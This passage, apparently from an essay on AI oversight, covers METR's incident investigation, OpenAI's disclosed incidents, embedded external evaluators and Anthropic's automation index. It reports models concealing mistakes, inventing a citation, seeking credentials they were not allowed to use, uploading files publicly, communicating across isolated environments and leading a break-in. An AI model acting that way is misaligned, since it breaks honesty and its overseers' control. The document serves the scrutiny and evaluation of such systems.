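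METR also acknowledges a conflict of interest that better access would not remove. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from calling in investigators. This affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory after serious incidents. The comparison is fair because an airline can't decide which part of a flight the board may study.

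### Incidents that a company reports itself

In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News, its models had concealed mistakes, invented a citation, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that should have been isolated. OpenAI also published a framework for tracking and reporting such incidents, which it follows voluntarily.

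Other developers can use these reports to check their own models for the same faults, and the reports give them very little help in building better ones. But outsiders don't know how many incidents OpenAI left out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". California has yet to prove this and may be counting less serious events. Still, six examples aren't enough to work out how often OpenAI's models misbehave or whether they are getting better.

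### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before then, as OpenAI did with the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see from the model alone. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

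Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this in September. On 12 September, Sam Altman offered evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI's announcement ten days later named no partner and set no access terms.

In October Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need it.

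In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice models doing so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the terms of Apollo's agreement. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier trial in which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents.

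| | What the evaluators see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August (2 people) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | The public gets a broad summary of a 61-page report, and the evaluators can't disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October (6 people) | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to talk | It can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but can't block publication |
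| Apollo at OpenAI, for four months (6 people) | Code, training data, reasoning traces and intermediate models, for agreed questions | It chooses which staff Apollo meets and can remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous of the three, and METR can tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but an extra rule bars it from publishing what an employee tells it in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentions a failed safety test and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its findings.

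Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly abandoning. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A pilot can reasonably start small, but Altman promised "employee-like access", and employees can talk to their colleagues without asking first.

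The main concern about Anthropic's arrangement is money. Anthropic directly pays the first evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture. Constantin puts the payment at no less than $1 billion over five years, but *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety, so the fee is unclear. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic and is the largest customer for its programming tool, Claude Code. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms should not assess a laboratory if they have other significant business with it. Anthropic agrees that funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and says it is paying because neither exists yet.

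### What inspection gives and what it leaves out

Defenders of structured access can tell both sides of the argument over open data that their approach reveals risks while passing on little capability. The Hugging Face records support this. The public got 30 excerpts and a 91-page analysis instead of the full transcripts. If the average transcript were three million tokens long (an illustrative figure), 1,300 of them would contain about 3.9 billion tokens, about 60 per cent as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1's reasoning into smaller models. They would also be full of worked examples of hacking. Publishing them would have given a valuable dataset to every developer and every criminal training a model.

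Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same reason for sharing information with evaluators instead of publishing it. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Sharing it privately offers less protection against the evaluators who work on site. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, and in the monitoring trial OpenAI had the visitors accompanied and kept their laptops on the premises. Some evaluators also help improve the product directly. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help debug OpenAI's training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

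Few organisations have the skills and trust to do these inspections, and METR took part in all but one of the arrangements in the table. Earlier in the year, it also studied internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One experienced evaluator can compare companies, but if METR overlooks a kind of failure, it may overlook it at every company it inspects. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions can also invite someone else next time. The arrangement also makes METR an attractive target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

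METR published its methods in detail, but other researchers can't repeat the work. A university group that doubts METR's account of the agents' motives, for example, can't read the transcripts to check it. OpenAI is the only other organization known to have repeated any of the analysis, and the only part it is known to have repeated is the test of how complete the first transcripts were. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company could make inspections more repeatable by keeping the records and admitting a second team chosen by its critics. Agents' transcripts don't raise the same privacy problem as customers' conversations, so the main obstacles would be secrecy and security.

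Structured access also doesn't help a start-up or an academic build a competing model. It addresses the complaint that outsiders can't check whether powerful systems are safe, but it doesn't make those systems less concentrated.

### Publishing the speed of automation

In the same week as OpenAI's six incidents, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. To count as leading, Claude must take a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves the work. Scripps News adds that about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering inside the company at any time, and that Claude plays some part in 90 per cent of the work.

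Anthropic presented the figures as a reason for more scrutiny, because models that speed up their own development could become harder for people to understand and control. Legislators can hardly regulate this process without knowing how far it has gone.

The same figures could make a race worse. They are a form of openness about capabilities, which Bostrom considered separately from openness about methods. A rival that sees the share rise from almost zero to 26 per cent in about seven months may conclude that Anthropic will soon be too far ahead to catch, and cut its own testing to keep up. Investors and customers may read the index as an advertisement for Claude.

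How much the index intensifies a race depends on what rivals already knew. OpenAI and Google use their own agents to write code and can measure how much work these agents do. They can use the index to see roughly how they compare with Anthropic, but it contains no data or code that would help them automate faster. Governments and the public knew much less, so they probably learned the most. Boise State Public Radio reports that a recent account of Anthropic's automation raised concern about AI systems building more powerful ones by themselves, and that some people in the field want regulation to prevent this. That is modest evidence that such disclosures encourage restraint, at least in public debate. Scripps News noted at the time that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both supported slowing down but continued to build.

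The index would be more useful for restraint if outsiders could verify it and other companies published the same measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the company's claims relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR has since reviewed the August edition too, so at least one outside group is checking this kind of claim. But Anthropic chose its own definition of "leads", and a rival using a looser one could report 50 per cent without being any further ahead. A company considering a pause needs to know whether its competitors have slowed down as well, which it can't learn from an index that only Anthropic publishes.
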